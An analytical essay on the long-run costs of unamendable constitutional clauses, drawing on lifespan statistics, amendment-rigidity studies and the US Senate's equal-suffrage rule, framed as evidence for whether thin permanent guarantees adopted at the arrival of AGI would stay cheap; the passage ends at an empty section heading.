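# Long-run costs of unamendable constitutional rules, and what they suggest about permanent guarantees after AGI

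## What unamendable rules are and how their costs can be counted

An unamendable rule, which lawyers also call an eternity clause, is a constitutional provision that nobody may lawfully change, even through the constitution's own amendment procedure. Drafters have written such rules since the seventeenth century to protect things as different as freedom of conscience, republican government, official languages and public ownership of land. Many of the societies that lived under these rules have since changed a great deal. Their experience is relevant to whether the drawbacks of permanent guarantees would stay small if governments adopted a few at the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do nearly all the intellectual work that people do.

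Such a guarantee might promise every person a minimum income, a vote, and safety from killing or torture by the state or its machines. It might also forbid any group to use AI to seize sole control of a country. This is a deliberately thin guarantee, which covers few matters and leaves almost everything else to later decision. It is appealing because it would cost a rich society little. But changing circumstances can alter what a fixed rule costs or does, which political scientists call drift. For example, a fixed sum per head costs little if output per head grows a hundredfold, but could cost a great deal if the number of recipients grew faster than output.

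### Degrees of entrenchment

Entrenchment means making a rule harder to change than ordinary law. Ordinary law is not entrenched. Under section 53 of South Africa's constitution, "all questions before the Assembly are decided by a majority of the votes cast", so this year's majority can repeal what last year's majority enacted. Organic laws, which legislatures pass by a special procedure, are slightly harder to change. According to the OECD's comparative study of its member countries' constitutions, this procedure typically requires a special quorum, and less commonly a larger majority or compulsory court review.

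Other rules can be amended, but only by a supermajority. ConstitutionNet's *Constitutional provisions providing different thresholds for the amendment of the constitution* uses section 74 of the South African constitution as its example. Changing section 1, which lists the country's founding values, takes "a supporting vote of at least 75 per cent" of the National Assembly's members and the votes of six of the nine provinces in the second chamber. Changing the bill of rights takes two thirds of the Assembly and six provinces. The 75 per cent rule also applies to changes to the rule itself. Without that, a two-thirds majority could first lower the threshold and then rewrite the founding values, which is why the OECD says any tiered system must protect its own thresholds. Some countries entrench only a few provisions. Israel's parliament passes its Basic Laws by simple majority, but *The Landscape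 of Constitutional Amendments* notes that it needs 80 of its 120 votes to extend its own term.

*An Institutional Approach to Constitutional Rigidity* uses a small model to show how a higher voting threshold widens the range of provisions that cannot be changed. Seven legislators stand in a line from left to right, and each prefers the policy at their own position. If a change needs five votes, a provision at position 3 cannot move right, because members 1, 2 and 3 object and only four votes remain. It cannot move left either, and every provision from position 3 to position 5 is frozen in the same way. If a change needs six votes, the frozen zone runs from position 2 to position 6. In general, with $n$ members and $q$ required votes, where $q$ is more than half of $n$, the zone runs from position $n - q + 1$ to position $q$.

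Even under unanimity, though, the zone reaches only from the first member to the last. If circumstances change so much that all seven come to prefer something outside it, they can amend. An unamendable clause removes that possibility. Article 89 of the French constitution has a short example: "The republican form of government shall not be the object of any amendment." ConstitutionNet's *Limitations to constitutional amendments* advises drafters not to take such a step lightly, since even consensus in parliament with strong popular support might not be enough to alter the text. Once drift sets in, the most important feature of an unamendable clause is that it stays in place even when nearly everyone agrees it has become a bad rule, whereas a rule protected by a supermajority requirement, however steep, could then be amended.

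The remaining option is replacement, which means adopting a new constitution without following the old one's amendment procedure. *Eternity Clause* (Witkowski and Serowaniec, 2021) reports the usual scholarly view that the "eternity" is relative because the makers of a new constitution are not bound by the old one's clauses. *Towards A Theory of Constitutional Unamendability* (Roznai, 2017) gives this view a theoretical basis. The people hold the original power to make a constitution, and they delegate a lesser power to revise it to parliament or whoever else may amend it. An unamendable clause limits only the delegated power, so the people remain free to make a new constitution. In practice, citizens who want to alter one sentence may have to put the whole document at risk.

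### Limits that courts imply

India's constitution has no unamendable clause. Article 368 lets Parliament amend it by a two-thirds vote in each house, with ratification by half the states for some subjects. In 1973 the Supreme Court decided *Kesavananda Bharati v. State of Kerala*, in which the head of a Hindu monastery challenged Kerala's land reform and the constitutional amendments that shielded such laws from the courts. The court held, by seven votes to six, that Parliament may amend any article but may not alter the constitution's "basic structure".

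The majority did not agree on what the basic structure contains. Chief Justice Sikri named the supremacy of the constitution, republican and democratic government, secularism, the separation of powers and federalism, and other judges gave their own lists. In 1975 the Court used the doctrine to strike down an amendment that would have put Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's disputed election beyond judicial review. Parliament responded in 1976 with an amendment declaring that its amending power had no limits. The Court struck that down too in *Minerva Mills* (1980), holding that a limited amending power was itself part of the basic structure.

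Roznai defends limits of this kind with the same idea of delegation, arguing that a body that holds its power under a constitution cannot use that power to destroy the constitution's foundations. One objection is that drafters who wanted to forbid certain amendments could have said so in the text. Courts have mostly sided with Roznai. The OECD describes a growing number of constitutional courts that have adopted some version of the doctrine, usually without an eternity clause, though a few constitutions, including Hungary's, restrict courts' review of amendments. The Indian approach makes costs hard to estimate in advance because nobody can know which reforms judges will rule out, although judges can keep costs down by reading a principle narrowly when a rigid reading would do harm.

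### How common the clauses are

The early examples are American. The Fundamental Constitutions of Carolina, which John Locke helped to draft in 1669, were to remain "sacred and unalterable" forever, but the colony's proprietors issued a revised version the next year. Pennsylvania's charter of 1701 let the governor and six sevenths of the assembly together change most of it, but nobody could change the article on liberty of conscience. New Jersey and Delaware put unamendable provisions into their constitutions in 1776. Norway's unamendable clause, adopted in 1814, is the oldest still in force. French republicans added one to their constitution in 1884, after more than a decade of quarrels with monarchists, and many other countries copied it.

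The great spread came after 1945 and again after 1989, in countries leaving dictatorship behind. Published counts of the result differ, mainly because their scope differs:

| Constitutions counted | With an unamendable clause | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 742 national constitutions from 1789 to 2015, in force or defunct | 212 | about 28% |
| 57 national constitutions in force in Europe and post-socialist Central Asia at the end of 2015 | 19 | about 33% |
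| 193 written constitutions in force, as Witkowski and Serowaniec report | 59 | 30.6% |

Historical totals count every constitution equally, whether it lasted three years or two centuries, and they count a country again each time it replaces its constitution. They still show a clear upward trend. By Roznai's figures, unamendable provisions appeared in 17 per cent of constitutions enacted from 1789 to 1944, 27 per cent of those enacted from 1945 to 1988, and 53 per cent of those enacted from 1989 to 2013. Such counts depend on express wording. Constitute's *Unamendable provisions*, a topic page built on the Comparative Constitutions Project's dataset, covers only limits that a constitution's text expressly states, so it excludes India, which has one of the most powerful sets of limits anywhere.

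Drafters usually choose what to protect in response to the last disaster. *Dead Hand Constitutionalism* makes this point with Germany's clause, written after National Socialism. This is a sensible way to choose, but it gives little protection against harms nobody foresaw.

### Why bind successors at all

One argument for permanence is credible commitment. Two sides that have been fighting may both prefer a settlement, yet neither will disarm if the other can win an election and repeal the terms. A promise is more credible if no later majority can lawfully remove it. Suteu (2017), in *Eternity clauses in post-conflict and post-authoritarian constitution-making*, finds that drafters in transitions use unamendable rules in this way to protect the core of the political deal: presidential term limits, the form of the state, the territorial division of power, secularism or an official religion.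 The other main argument is that permanent rules protect minorities, who cannot protect themselves by voting because they are outvoted. Both arguments assume some distrust of the people who will govern later. Amendment rules of every kind reflect both faith and distrust in political actors, as the constitutional scholar Richard Albert observes, but an unamendable clause reflects very little faith.

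The classic objection is that the dead should not rule the living. Thomas Jefferson made it in a letter from Paris to James Madison in September 1789, while Madison was steering the Bill of Rights through Congress. "The earth belongs in usufruct to the living", Jefferson wrote, meaning that each generation may use it but may not burden it for the next. He calculated from French mortality tables that half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead in 18 years and 8 months. He rounded this to 19 years, took it as the length of a generation, and concluded that every constitution and law should expire after that time. He thought a power of repeal would not do as well, because factions, bribery and the difficulty of assembling the people keep bad laws in force long after the majority has turned against them.

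Madison answered in February 1790 that a government lapsing every 19 years would lose the respect that comes with age, and that each expiry would invite a struggle over what came next. Property would also lose value as the date approached. He argued that the living can fairly inherit obligations from the dead because they also inherit improvements, and because some debts, such as those from a war of defence, are incurred mainly for the benefit of posterity. He also held that people tacitly consent to a law when they could repeal it but leave it standing.

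Madison's position is the stronger one for ordinary constitutions. But his argument from consent depends on people being able to repeal the rules, which an unamendable clause prevents. Silence about a rule that nobody can change is weak evidence that people accept it. His argument about inherited benefits still applies, because a later generation might owe something for a peace that the clause secured. How much it owes depends on the clause's costs since then and on its remaining value.

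### Four kinds of cost

The costs of an entrenched rule fall into four kinds, which need different evidence.

1. Direct expense is the money or resources that compliance takes. A constitutional pension guarantee is the plain case, since the payments appear in public accounts.
2. Policies forgone are the laws and reforms that a government would have adopted if the rule had not stood in the way. In 2003 Bulgaria's Constitutional Court blocked large parts of a planned reform of the judiciary by reading the entrenched provisions very broadly. No budget line records a loss of that kind.
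3. Workarounds take effort: litigation, strained interpretation, parallel institutions. Article 9 of Japan's constitution, which is very hard to amend though not unamendable, declares that the country will never maintain armed forces. Japan has had Self-Defense Forces since 1954, on a government reading that the article permits the minimum needed for self-defence, and lawyers and politicians have argued over that reading ever since.
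4. Breakdown is the end of the constitutional order itself, through a coup, a revolution or a forced replacement. The French National Assembly made the constitution of 1791 unamendable for ten years, as Roznai recounts, and an insurrection overthrew the monarchy at its centre in August 1792. War and the king's conduct did most of the damage. The ban on amendment did leave reformers without a lawful way to alter the king's position.

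These costs can replace one another. A government gives up fewer policies if it finds an easy workaround, and may face a crisis if it finds none. A low figure for one cost is therefore weak evidence that the total is low.

None of them means much until one asks what would have happened without the clause. For any year $t$ the net cost is roughly

$$N_t = E_t + F_t + W_t + B_t - H_t$$

where $E$ is direct expense, $F$ the value of policies forgone, $W$ the effort spent on workarounds, $B$ the added chance of breakdown multiplied by the damage it would do, and $H$ the harm that the clause prevented. Each term is a difference between the country as it is and the same country with the same rule in a weaker form, say in ordinary law. Take a treasury that pays 10 billion a year under a pension guarantee. If the legislature would have cut the bill to 8 billion had it been free to, the clause costs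 the treasury 2 billion. Even that sum goes to pensioners, so the loss to society as a whole is smaller, or at any rate different: it is whatever better use the money would have had.

The term $H$ is the hardest to estimate. When a clause works perfectly, the people who would have abolished elections or expelled a minority never try, so there may be no evidence of what it prevented. Because its costs do appear in budgets and court reports, case studies tend to make entrenched rules look worse than they were.

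The opposite mistake is to credit a clause with protection it could not give. Ukraine's constitution forbids amendments that would violate the country's territorial indivisibility, but Suteu notes that this made little difference in Crimea in 2014. Russia did not need to use Ukraine's amendment procedure. Hungary's case is less clear. In 2011 the governing party, Fidesz, used its two-thirds majority to adopt a new constitution that weakened independent institutions. Halmai (2019), in *Transitional Constitutional Unamendability?*, asks whether unamendable provisions can help entrench constitutional principles in countries with little constitutional culture. An eternity clause would have given Hungary's Constitutional Court a ground for resisting. But parliament also elects that court's judges by a two-thirds majority, so the resistance might not have lasted long.

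## Amendment difficulty and the lifespan of constitutions

Breakdown is the easiest of the four costs to study statistically, because the end of a constitution is a public event with a date. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007), in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, collected these dates for independent states from 1789 to 2006 and found that constitutions that are hard to amend end much sooner. Two of the three later published a result that casts doubt on how the study measured amendment difficulty, and political scientists still disagree about it.

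### How long constitutions last

In this dataset, a constitution's life begins when it comes into force and ends when the country replaces or formally suspends it. Amending a constitution does not end its life. The United States Constitution counts as a replacement for the Articles of Confederation, rather than an amendment to them, because the framers ignored the Articles' amendment procedure.

Replacing a constitution generally changes it far more than amending it does. Elkins and colleagues compared texts on 92 features. After a year with amendments, a constitution correlated at 0.98 with its earlier version, where 1 would be a perfect match. A replacement correlated at only 0.53 with the constitution before it. The labels can be misleading, though. South Korea has overhauled its entire constitution several times through formal amendment, while Afghanistan made minor changes in 1990 and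 called the result a new constitution.

The count came to 792 constitutional systems. By 2006, countries had replaced 518 of them and suspended 82, leaving 192 in force. The mean lifespan was 17 years. Half of all constitutions last no more than 18 years, and 19 per cent last 50 (25 per cent in a later passage of the same paper). About 7 per cent last less than two years. The mean is 32 years in Western Europe, 19 in Asia, 12.4 in Latin America and 10.2 in Africa. The average was 21 years up to the First World War and has been 12 years since, and the decline remains after controlling for other measured differences between the periods.

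Elkins and two colleagues published revised estimates in a book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009). The blurb on the publisher's page says that only half of constitutions last more than nine years, but the version on a University of Illinois page says nineteen. Nineteen is almost certainly right. Tsebelis (2025), in *Time Inconsistency and Other Correlates of Constitutional Length*, cites page 129 of the book for a median of nineteen years, and a median of nine would be hard to reconcile with the 2007 estimate of 18. Coincidentally, Jefferson wanted every constitution to expire after nineteen years. Constitutions last longer in democracies. In an interview for The Sun's *made to be broken*, Richard Albert gives an average of 43 years, which he credits to the same three scholars.

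### Why a hard procedure might shorten a constitution's life

Elkins and colleagues begin with a president or prime minister who wants to do something the constitution forbids, often during a war or another crisis. The leader can drop the idea, lawfully change the constitution or its interpretation, or discard the constitution. Dropping the idea becomes more attractive if citizens and other officials are likely to resist. If the leader goes ahead anyway, an easy amendment procedure reduces the effort needed to act lawfully, and the constitution survives in altered form.

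Brazil's constitution of 1934 would have prevented President Getúlio Vargas from being re-elected in 1938. He declared it void in 1937 and issued another that restricted him less. Several later Latin American presidents, including some in Brazil, Argentina and Colombia, also wanted to stay in office longer than their constitutions allowed, but they won amendments and their constitutions stayed in force. Bolivia's constitution of 1828 forbade any amendment until 1838, and the country had a new constitution by 1831.

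These examples also show that a constitution's long life is a mixed achievement. The constitutions that outlasted ambitious presidents did so by dropping a limit on presidents. A constitution's survival does little to help someone who relies on a particular guarantee if that guarantee has changed.

### The survival model

The study tested the theory with a survival model, a method that medical researchers use to study how long patients live. The model estimates the hazard rate, the chance that a constitution ends in a given year if it has survived until then. It can also use data from constitutions that are still in force. For example, if a constitution was adopted in 1990 and was still in force in 2006, its full lifespan is unknown but longer than 15 years. Averaging only the constitutions that have ended would leave out this information and make lifespans look too short.

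Their main results come from a Weibull model, in which the hazard at age $t$ is

$$h(t) = p\,t^{\,p-1}\,e^{\beta_0 + \beta x}$$

Here $x$ stands for the features of the constitution and its country, and $\beta$ for their estimated effects. The number $p$ sets how the hazard changes with age. The hazard would be constant if $p$ were 1, but the estimated $p$ is below 1, so the hazard falls as the constitution gets older. Each feature multiplies the hazard by the same factor at every age.

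The data covered 12,454 country-years in 185 countries, during which 571 constitutions ended. A coup more than doubled the hazard of a constitution ending, and defeat in war raised it by about half. The hazard was 43 per cent lower where a court had the power of constitutional review. The authors attribute this to judges' ability to adapt a text by reinterpreting it. Ratification by referendum or by an elected convention was associated with longer-lived constitutions in democracies but not in autocracies.

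Ease of amendment was harder to measure, because nobody can read it straight off the text. Three quarters of a single chamber might be harder or easier to win than bare majorities in two chambers and a referendum. Elkins and colleagues let the historical record set the weights, in two steps:

1. They estimated the chance of an amendment in each country-year from the formal procedure: how many bodies take part, which ones, and what majority the legislature needs. The same equation included the wars, coups, wealth and other conditions that might make reform more or less likely whatever the procedure.
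2. They set all those other conditions to their average values and recalculated the chance of amendment. Differences in the resulting score could then come only from the procedure.

This score had one of the largest effects in the study. A constitution scoring one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) above the mean had a 70 per cent chance of lasting to age 50, compared with 13 per cent for one scoring one standard deviation below it. In the study's plot of the two cases, the yearly chance of amendment is 18 per cent for the easy procedure and 1 per cent for the hard one.

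### From survival chances to yearly risk

A chance of reaching 50 is easier to compare with other risks if one turns it into a risk per year. Suppose that the hazard is constant at $h$. The share of constitutions still alive after 50 years is then $e^{-50h}$, so

$$h = -\frac{\ln S(50)}{50}$$

where $S(50)$ is the chance of reaching 50. For the easy procedure this gives $-\ln(0.70)/50$, or about 0.7 per cent a year. For the hard one it gives $-\ln(0.13)/50$, or about 4.1 per cent.

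| Constitutions | Chance of reaching 50 | Constant yearly hazard | Age by which half would be gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to amend (one standard deviation above the mean) | 70% | 0.7% | 97 |
| Hard to amend (one standard deviation below) | 13% | 4.1% | 17 |
| All constitutions | 19% | 3.3% | 21 |

The last row shows the error from assuming a constant hazard. Under that simplification, half of all constitutions would end by age 21, but half actually end by age 18. The survival curve implies that the hazard is higher early on, at about 3.9 per cent a year up to age 18 and about 3.0 per cent a year from then to age 50.

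A Weibull curve through those two points has a $p$ of about 0.86. If the same shape holds for the hard-to-amend constitutions, their yearly risk falls from about 6 per cent at age one to 3.5 per cent at 50. For the easy-to-amend ones, it falls from about 1.1 to 0.6 per cent. The ratio between the two groups is about 5.7 to 1 whatever the shape, because ease of amendment multiplies the hazard equally at every age in the model.

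Even the Weibull curve oversimplifies the record, because it can only rise steadily, fall steadily or stay flat. A plot of the hazard without that restriction shows two peaks, at around age ten and age thirty-five, and little sign of constitutions stabilizing until almost age fifty.

### The challenge from amendment culture

In *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?*, Ginsburg and Melton (2015) questioned whether anyone had measured amendment difficulty properly. Scholars had built several indices of it, but only three pairs of indices had a correlation above 0.5. The index from Ginsburg and Melton's own research project was negatively correlated with another, so constitutions that ranked as rigid on one tended to rank as flexible on the other.

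Constitutional rigidity is hard to measure partly because drafters have two main ways to make amendment difficult. They can require a large majority or the agreement of several bodies, and they often use one in place of the other. In *Constitutional Rigidity and Amendment Rate*, Tsebelis (2025) found that 89 per cent of democracies that need only one body's consent also require a two-thirds majority or more, compared with 52 per cent of those that need the consent of three. Bulgaria requires three quarters of a single chamber, while Australia requires simple majorities in both houses and a referendum. An index of rigidity will therefore rank Bulgaria higher if it mainly counts votes and Australia higher if it mainly counts bodies.

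Ginsburg and Melton proposed that how often countries amend their constitutions depends on "amendment culture", which they define as a society's shared attitude to whether amendment is desirable, regardless of the particular proposal. They cite the United Kingdom as a country where only politics limits change, since it has no entrenched constitution but its politicians are slow to change basic rules. To measure culture elsewhere, they used the amendment rate of each country's previous constitution. Across 790 constitutions, this rate predicted amendment better than the formal rules did. The effects of the formal rules were never statistically significant and were often the opposite of what was expected.

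If that result holds, it also weakens the lifespan study. The 2007 ease score is built from the predicted effects of formal procedures. If procedures have little effect after allowing for culture, the score may reflect some other feature of the countries that chose them, and the contrast between 70 and 13 per cent may have little to do with amendment rules. Contiades and Fotiadou (2016), in *The Determinants of Constitutional Amendability*, point out how far the researchers had moved from their 2009 book, which was optimistic that drafters could design constitutions to last longer.

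The measure of culture also has problems. Contiades and Fotiadou doubt that a single number can represent a country's legal traditions, party system, judicial review and constitutional ethos. Countries also often keep the old amendment procedure when they replace a constitution, so the previous amendment rate partly reflects that procedure. Using the rate to measure culture therefore attributes some of the procedure's effect to culture.

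The United States shows how this can happen. *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* explains that the country scores as fossilised on this kind of measure because nobody amended its first constitution, the Articles of Confederation. But amending the Articles required the consent of every state legislature, and in 1782 Rhode Island alone blocked an amendment that would have let Congress tax imports. Politicians of the time were willing to amend the Articles, and when they could not, they wrote a new constitution.

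### Tsebelis's reply

Tsebelis agrees that earlier statistical studies found little, but he thinks researchers looked for the wrong pattern. Rigid procedures prevent amendments, while under flexible ones the number of amendments depends on what politicians want. Rigid constitutions should therefore have uniformly low amendment rates, and flexible ones should have higher average rates that vary widely. India and Spain, for instance, have similar rigidity scores, but India has amended its constitution more than ten times as often. An ordinary regression treats this variation as noise, so Tsebelis used a method that estimates the variation as well as the average.

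He applied it to the constitutions of 103 democracies in force in 2013. His index of rigidity approximates the size of the frozen zone in the earlier example of seven legislators, using the required majorities and the number of bodies involved. It leaves out actual amendment rates, because an index that includes them cannot fairly test whether rigidity reduces amendment. He also asked country experts to classify amendments as insignificant, significant or fundamental.

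On average, more rigid constitutions had fewer amendments. His estimates imply that a constitution at 0.5 on the index, near the flexible end, is amended in about 37 per cent of years, compared with 7 per cent for one at 1.5, near the rigid end. For significant and fundamental amendments together, the rates are about 18 and 3 per cent. The frequency of these more important amendments also varied much less among more rigid constitutions. For all amendments, the variation fell too, but not by a statistically significant amount, perhaps because countries can pass trivial changes under almost any procedure.

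These findings are fairly robust, but some are stronger than others. When Tsebelis restricted the sample to the 72 most democratic countries, rigidity still had a clear effect on how much the rate of important amendments varied, but its effect on the average rate weakened to the edge of statistical significance. In a smaller test on 57 countries, rigidity still mattered after he controlled for survey measures of political trust, group membership and civic activism. This check is useful, but it does not directly settle the disagreement with Ginsburg and Melton because they measured culture differently.

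Tsebelis better explains why the rules seemed not to matter. His evidence supports the view that formal rules set a ceiling on amendment, and that culture and politics determine how close a country comes to it. An unamendable clause sets the ceiling at zero, so no amendment culture can produce a lawful amendment, though culture may well influence whether people reinterpret the clause, ignore it or replace the constitution.

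His study cannot confirm that rigidity causes constitutions to collapse. He examined constitutions that were in force in 2013, so any that had already collapsed because nobody could amend them are missing from his sample. He also argues in *Changing the Rules* (2025), the book that contains both his chapters, that courts cannot be independent without rigidity. If politicians can easily amend the constitution, they can overturn any judgment they dislike.

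### Long constitutions and short ones

A thin guarantee is short by design, so evidence on length is relevant. Elkins and colleagues expected long constitutions to fail sooner, since detailed commitments give leaders more to object to. They found the reverse. The hazard is about three quarters lower for the longest texts than for the shortest, but that comparison spans a huge range, from 165 words in Bhutan's document of 1907 to more than 115,000 in India's constitution. If their scale runs between those two, going from 10,000 to 20,000 words lowers the hazard by only about a tenth, which fits their description of long constitutions as slightly more durable.

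Tsebelis instead took each democracy's actual amendment rate and subtracted the rate that its constitution's rigidity would predict. He calls the difference time inconsistency, because he reads it as a sign that a country has changed its mind about how stable its constitution should be. If a country is predicted to pass amendments in 20 years out of 100 but does so in 35, its time inconsistency is 0.15. Across 100 democracies, longer constitutions had larger gaps. When one constitution was twice as long as another, its gap was larger by roughly ten amendment years per century. However, length explained only 8 per cent of the variation, and the relationship was not statistically significant among the 33 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies.

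He also links long constitutions to lower income per head and more corruption. He suggests this is because long constitutions restrict governments in more ways, and some of those restrictions become obsolete. In *When more is less*, Tsebelis and Nardi give the example of Greece, whose 1975 constitution prohibits privatising universities. They argue that during the eurozone debt crisis, such provisions stopped some southern European governments from making reforms that other countries could have adopted by ordinary law. In 2024 the Greek parliament partly got around the prohibition by passing a law that lets foreign universities open branches, without amending the constitution.

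*Long constitutions are not garrulous, they are restrictive*, a post by Constitutional Change, treats frequent revision as proof that a constitution does real harm, on the ground that large majorities would not bother to amend a harmless text. This is reasonable for countries with demanding amendment procedures but less convincing where amendment is easy. The legal scholars Mila Versteeg and Emily Zackin, whom Tsebelis criticises, think a detailed constitution that is easy to amend lets voters give their representatives precise instructions and update them often, so they see frequent amendment of such a constitution as a sign that it is working.

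The cause of the correlation with income is also in doubt. Countries where people distrust officials may write long constitutions to restrain them, and the same distrust may go with corruption and slow growth. Tsebelis cites Brown's finding that the length of an American state's constitution helps predict its later economic performance. This makes it less likely that poverty simply leads to long constitutions, but something else could still cause both.

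The two findings on length are compatible. A long constitution can need constant amendment and stay in force because legislators keep amending it. Brazil's had 41,404 words when it was adopted in 1988. Three fifths of the legislators can amend it in two successive votes, and it has lasted much longer than the typical Latin American constitution. Permanent guarantees could not be amended, which is a reason to keep them few and general. But even a short rule can be very restrictive. The Greek ban on private universities takes up very little of the constitution, yet it closed off a whole area of policy.

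### From the death of a constitution to the cost of a clause

It is uncertain whether rigid amendment rules themselves shorten constitutions' lives, because drafters who expect trouble may insist on such rules. If two hostile groups write a constitution together, each will want a veto over changes, and the hostility rather than the veto may cause the settlement to collapse. Elkins and colleagues control for coups, wars, ethnic divisions and wealth, but they have no measure of how much the drafters distrusted one another. The rules probably account for some of the large effect they found, since their proposed mechanism is plausible and the history of the Articles of Confederation fits it. However, the gap between 0.7 and 4.1 per cent a year is better read as an upper estimate of the rules' influence than as its likely size.

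There is also little evidence about old constitutions. The study plots the hazard only for the first fifty years, because so few constitutions last longer, and does not estimate relative risks beyond that point. Sweden replaced its constitution in 1974 after 165 years, while Norway's of 1814 is still in force. A few cases like these cannot show whether risk keeps falling in a constitution's second century, let alone over much longer periods.

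The largest gap is between how long a whole constitution lasts and what one clause costs. In the formula for net cost, lifespan data bear only on $B$, the term for breakdown. They don't measure direct expense, lost policies or workarounds, all of which can accumulate while a constitution remains in force. They may also overstate $B$ for a thin guarantee, because the ease score describes the general amendment procedure, and a country can make one sentence permanent while leaving the rest easy to amend. A leader blocked by that sentence would still have a motive to overthrow the constitution, but leaders with other complaints could seek an amendment instead.

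The damage done by replacing a constitution also varies. About half of all replacements come within three years of a change of regime, in some cases from dictatorship to democracy. Contiades and Fotiadou repeat other scholars' warning that a long-lived constitution is not necessarily a good one. Replacement also may not remove the old clause. The correlation of 0.53 between old and new constitutions means that drafters keep much of what they inherit, and a clause with strong defenders may well pass into the new text.

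## Equal votes for every state in the United States Senate

The United States has kept one nearly permanent clause in force since 1789 and has taken a census every ten years since 1790, a record that can reveal more about the cost of a single clause than lifespan data can. Article V, which sets out how to amend the Constitution, provides that no state may lose its "equal Suffrage in the Senate" without its consent. Every state has two senators, whatever its population.

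The clause is not strictly unamendable, because a state may consent to losing its equal vote, so Norway's clause of 1814 remains the oldest strictly unamendable one. In practice the difference is small. Allocating Senate seats by population would reduce the voting weight of every state with a below-average population, currently 33 of the 50, and any one of them could block the change by refusing consent.

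### The bargain of 1787

Under the Articles of Confederation, each state had one vote in Congress. Many delegates from large states came to the Philadelphia convention of 1787 wanting representation by population in both chambers. Luther Martin of Maryland argued for equal votes in a speech on 28 June, published in University of Chicago Press' *Records of the Federal Convention*. He said that equal votes could not hurt the large states if all states had the same interests, and that unequal votes would endanger the small states if their interests differed.

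*Notes of Rufus King in the Federal Convention of 1787* records James Madison's warning on 7 July that, with equal votes, a minority could withhold its assent from necessary measures until the majority gave way, and that "a minority of People will appoint the Great Offices". Elbridge Gerry of Massachusetts said the same day that he preferred an imperfect government that most states would accept to a proper one that left some of them discontented, according to the Quill Project's *Records of the Federal Convention*. On 16 July the convention voted five states to four, with Massachusetts divided, for a compromise that based representation on population in the House and gave every state an equal vote in the Senate.

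The delegates made the states' equal Senate vote permanent two months later, on 15 September, two days before the signing, according to Madison's *The Debates in the Federal Convention of 1787*. Roger Sherman of Connecticut feared that three quarters of the states might one day abolish a small state or take away its equality in the Senate. He moved that no state should lose its equal vote, or suffer interference in its internal affairs, without its consent. Madison objected: "Begin with these special provisos, and every State will insist on them". The motion lost by eight states to three. Sherman then moved to strike out the amendment article and lost again. Gouverneur Morris of Pennsylvania offered a narrower motion that protected only the Senate vote. The delegates agreed to it without debate, which Madison attributed to "the circulating murmurs of the small States".

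### Population drift since 1790

Teaching American History's *All Numbers are as Reported in the 1790 Census* gives Virginia, the largest state, 747,610 people and Delaware, the smallest, 59,096. In 2020, according to infoDOCKET's *Data in the News* (2021), California had 39,538,223 and Wyoming 576,851. The ratios are

$$\frac{747{,}610}{59{,}096} \approx 12.7 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{39{,}538{,}223}{576{,}851} \approx 68.5$$

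The first ratio depends on whom one counts. Nearly two fifths of Virginia's people were enslaved, and among free people the ratio was only 9 to 1. Kentucky was still part of Virginia but had its own line in the census, and adding its people to Virginia's total raises the ratio to 13.9 to 1.

The population ratio between the largest and smallest states did not climb steadily. In 1900 New York had about 172 times as many people as Nevada, which Congress had admitted in 1864, when it was nearly empty and Republicans wanted its votes. In 1889 and 1890 Congress admitted six more western states, two of them by dividing Dakota Territory. Congress can admit a state by an ordinary majority, and the new state's equal vote in the Senate is then permanent. The framers fixed the number of votes per state but let later politicians decide how many small states there would be.

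The population ratio between the largest and smallest states also shows little about who controls the chamber. A better approach is to add up the populations of the smallest states, starting with the least populous, until they have enough senators to win or block a vote. The figures below use population estimates for July 2025.

| Smallest states that together could... | Share of the states' population, 1790 | Share, 2025 |
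|---|---|---|
| supply a majority of senators (7 of 13; 26 of 50) | 27% | 17.5% |
| block a constitutional amendment at ratification (4 of 13; 13 of 50) | 9% | 4.4% |

The 26 smallest states now have 59.6 million people and elect 52 of the 100 senators. By this measure the inequality has grown, but much less than the population ratio of the largest state to the smallest, which rose from 13 to 69. Small states also don't vote as a bloc. Vermont and Rhode Island usually side with one party, and Wyoming and the Dakotas with the other, so in practice no Senate majority represents only a sixth of the population. The distortion still matters when votes are close. In 2018 the 50 senators who confirmed Brett Kavanaugh to the Supreme Court represented less than half of the country's people, which is roughly what Madison had predicted about the great offices.

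### Effects on money, minorities and presidents

Small states receive more federal money per head, but this isn't enough to show that their Senate votes are the cause, because many of them are rural, have long roads to maintain or contain a great deal of federal land. In *Legislative Representation, Bargaining Power and the Distribution of Federal Funds* (2008), the economist Brian Knight addressed this problem by comparing the local projects that senators wrote into spending bills between 1995 and 2003 with those that House members wrote in. A small state has the same needs in both chambers but a larger share of the votes in the Senate. The Senate's projects favoured small states significantly more than the House's did.

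Knight traced over 80 per cent of this bias to two causes. Small states hold a disproportionate share of seats on the Senate committee that writes the bills. Their senators' votes also cost less to win, because a senator will support a package if the projects at home are worth more than the state's share of the tax bill, and small states pay a smaller share. Projects of this kind made up only about one per cent of federal spending, so his study is better evidence of how the bias arises than of its total size.

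Congress distributes larger sums through grant formulas. Frances Lee found in *Representation and Public Policy* (1998) that small states gained most from programmes in which Congress itself decides how to divide the money. The Patriot Act of 2001, for example, guaranteed each state at least 0.75 per cent of a fund for emergency preparedness. Together, the fifty states' guarantees took up 37.5 per cent of the fund, regardless of population or risk. Congress roughly halved the guarantee in 2007.

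Some of the small-state advantage may have other causes. *Why Do Small States Receive More Federal Money?* (Larcinese, Rizzo and Testa, 2013) argues that budgets adjust slowly, so federal spending per head falls behind in states with fast-growing populations. Most of this money is a transfer from taxpayers in large states to residents of small ones, so the country as a whole loses less than the full amount.

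Equal votes for every state give minority groups less weight in the Senate because of where their members live. In 2018, David Leonhardt of the *New York Times* calculated that the average white American had 0.35 senators per million residents, compared with 0.26 for Black Americans, 0.25 for Asian Americans and 0.19 for Hispanic Americans. More than two fifths of Hispanic Americans live in California and Texas, which together elect four senators. These figures measure voting weight and don't show how much policy would change if the weights were equal. The disparity is still a clear case of drift, because nobody in 1787 could have foreseen it and the clause's text has not changed.

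Equal suffrage also affects presidential elections, since each state has as many electors as it has senators and House members combined. If each state and the District of Columbia had two fewer electors, Al Gore would have beaten George W. Bush in 2000 by 225 to 211, though Donald Trump would still have won in 2016. An ordinary amendment could remove these two electors, because Article V protects only the states' equal votes in the Senate itself.

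### What the clause may have secured

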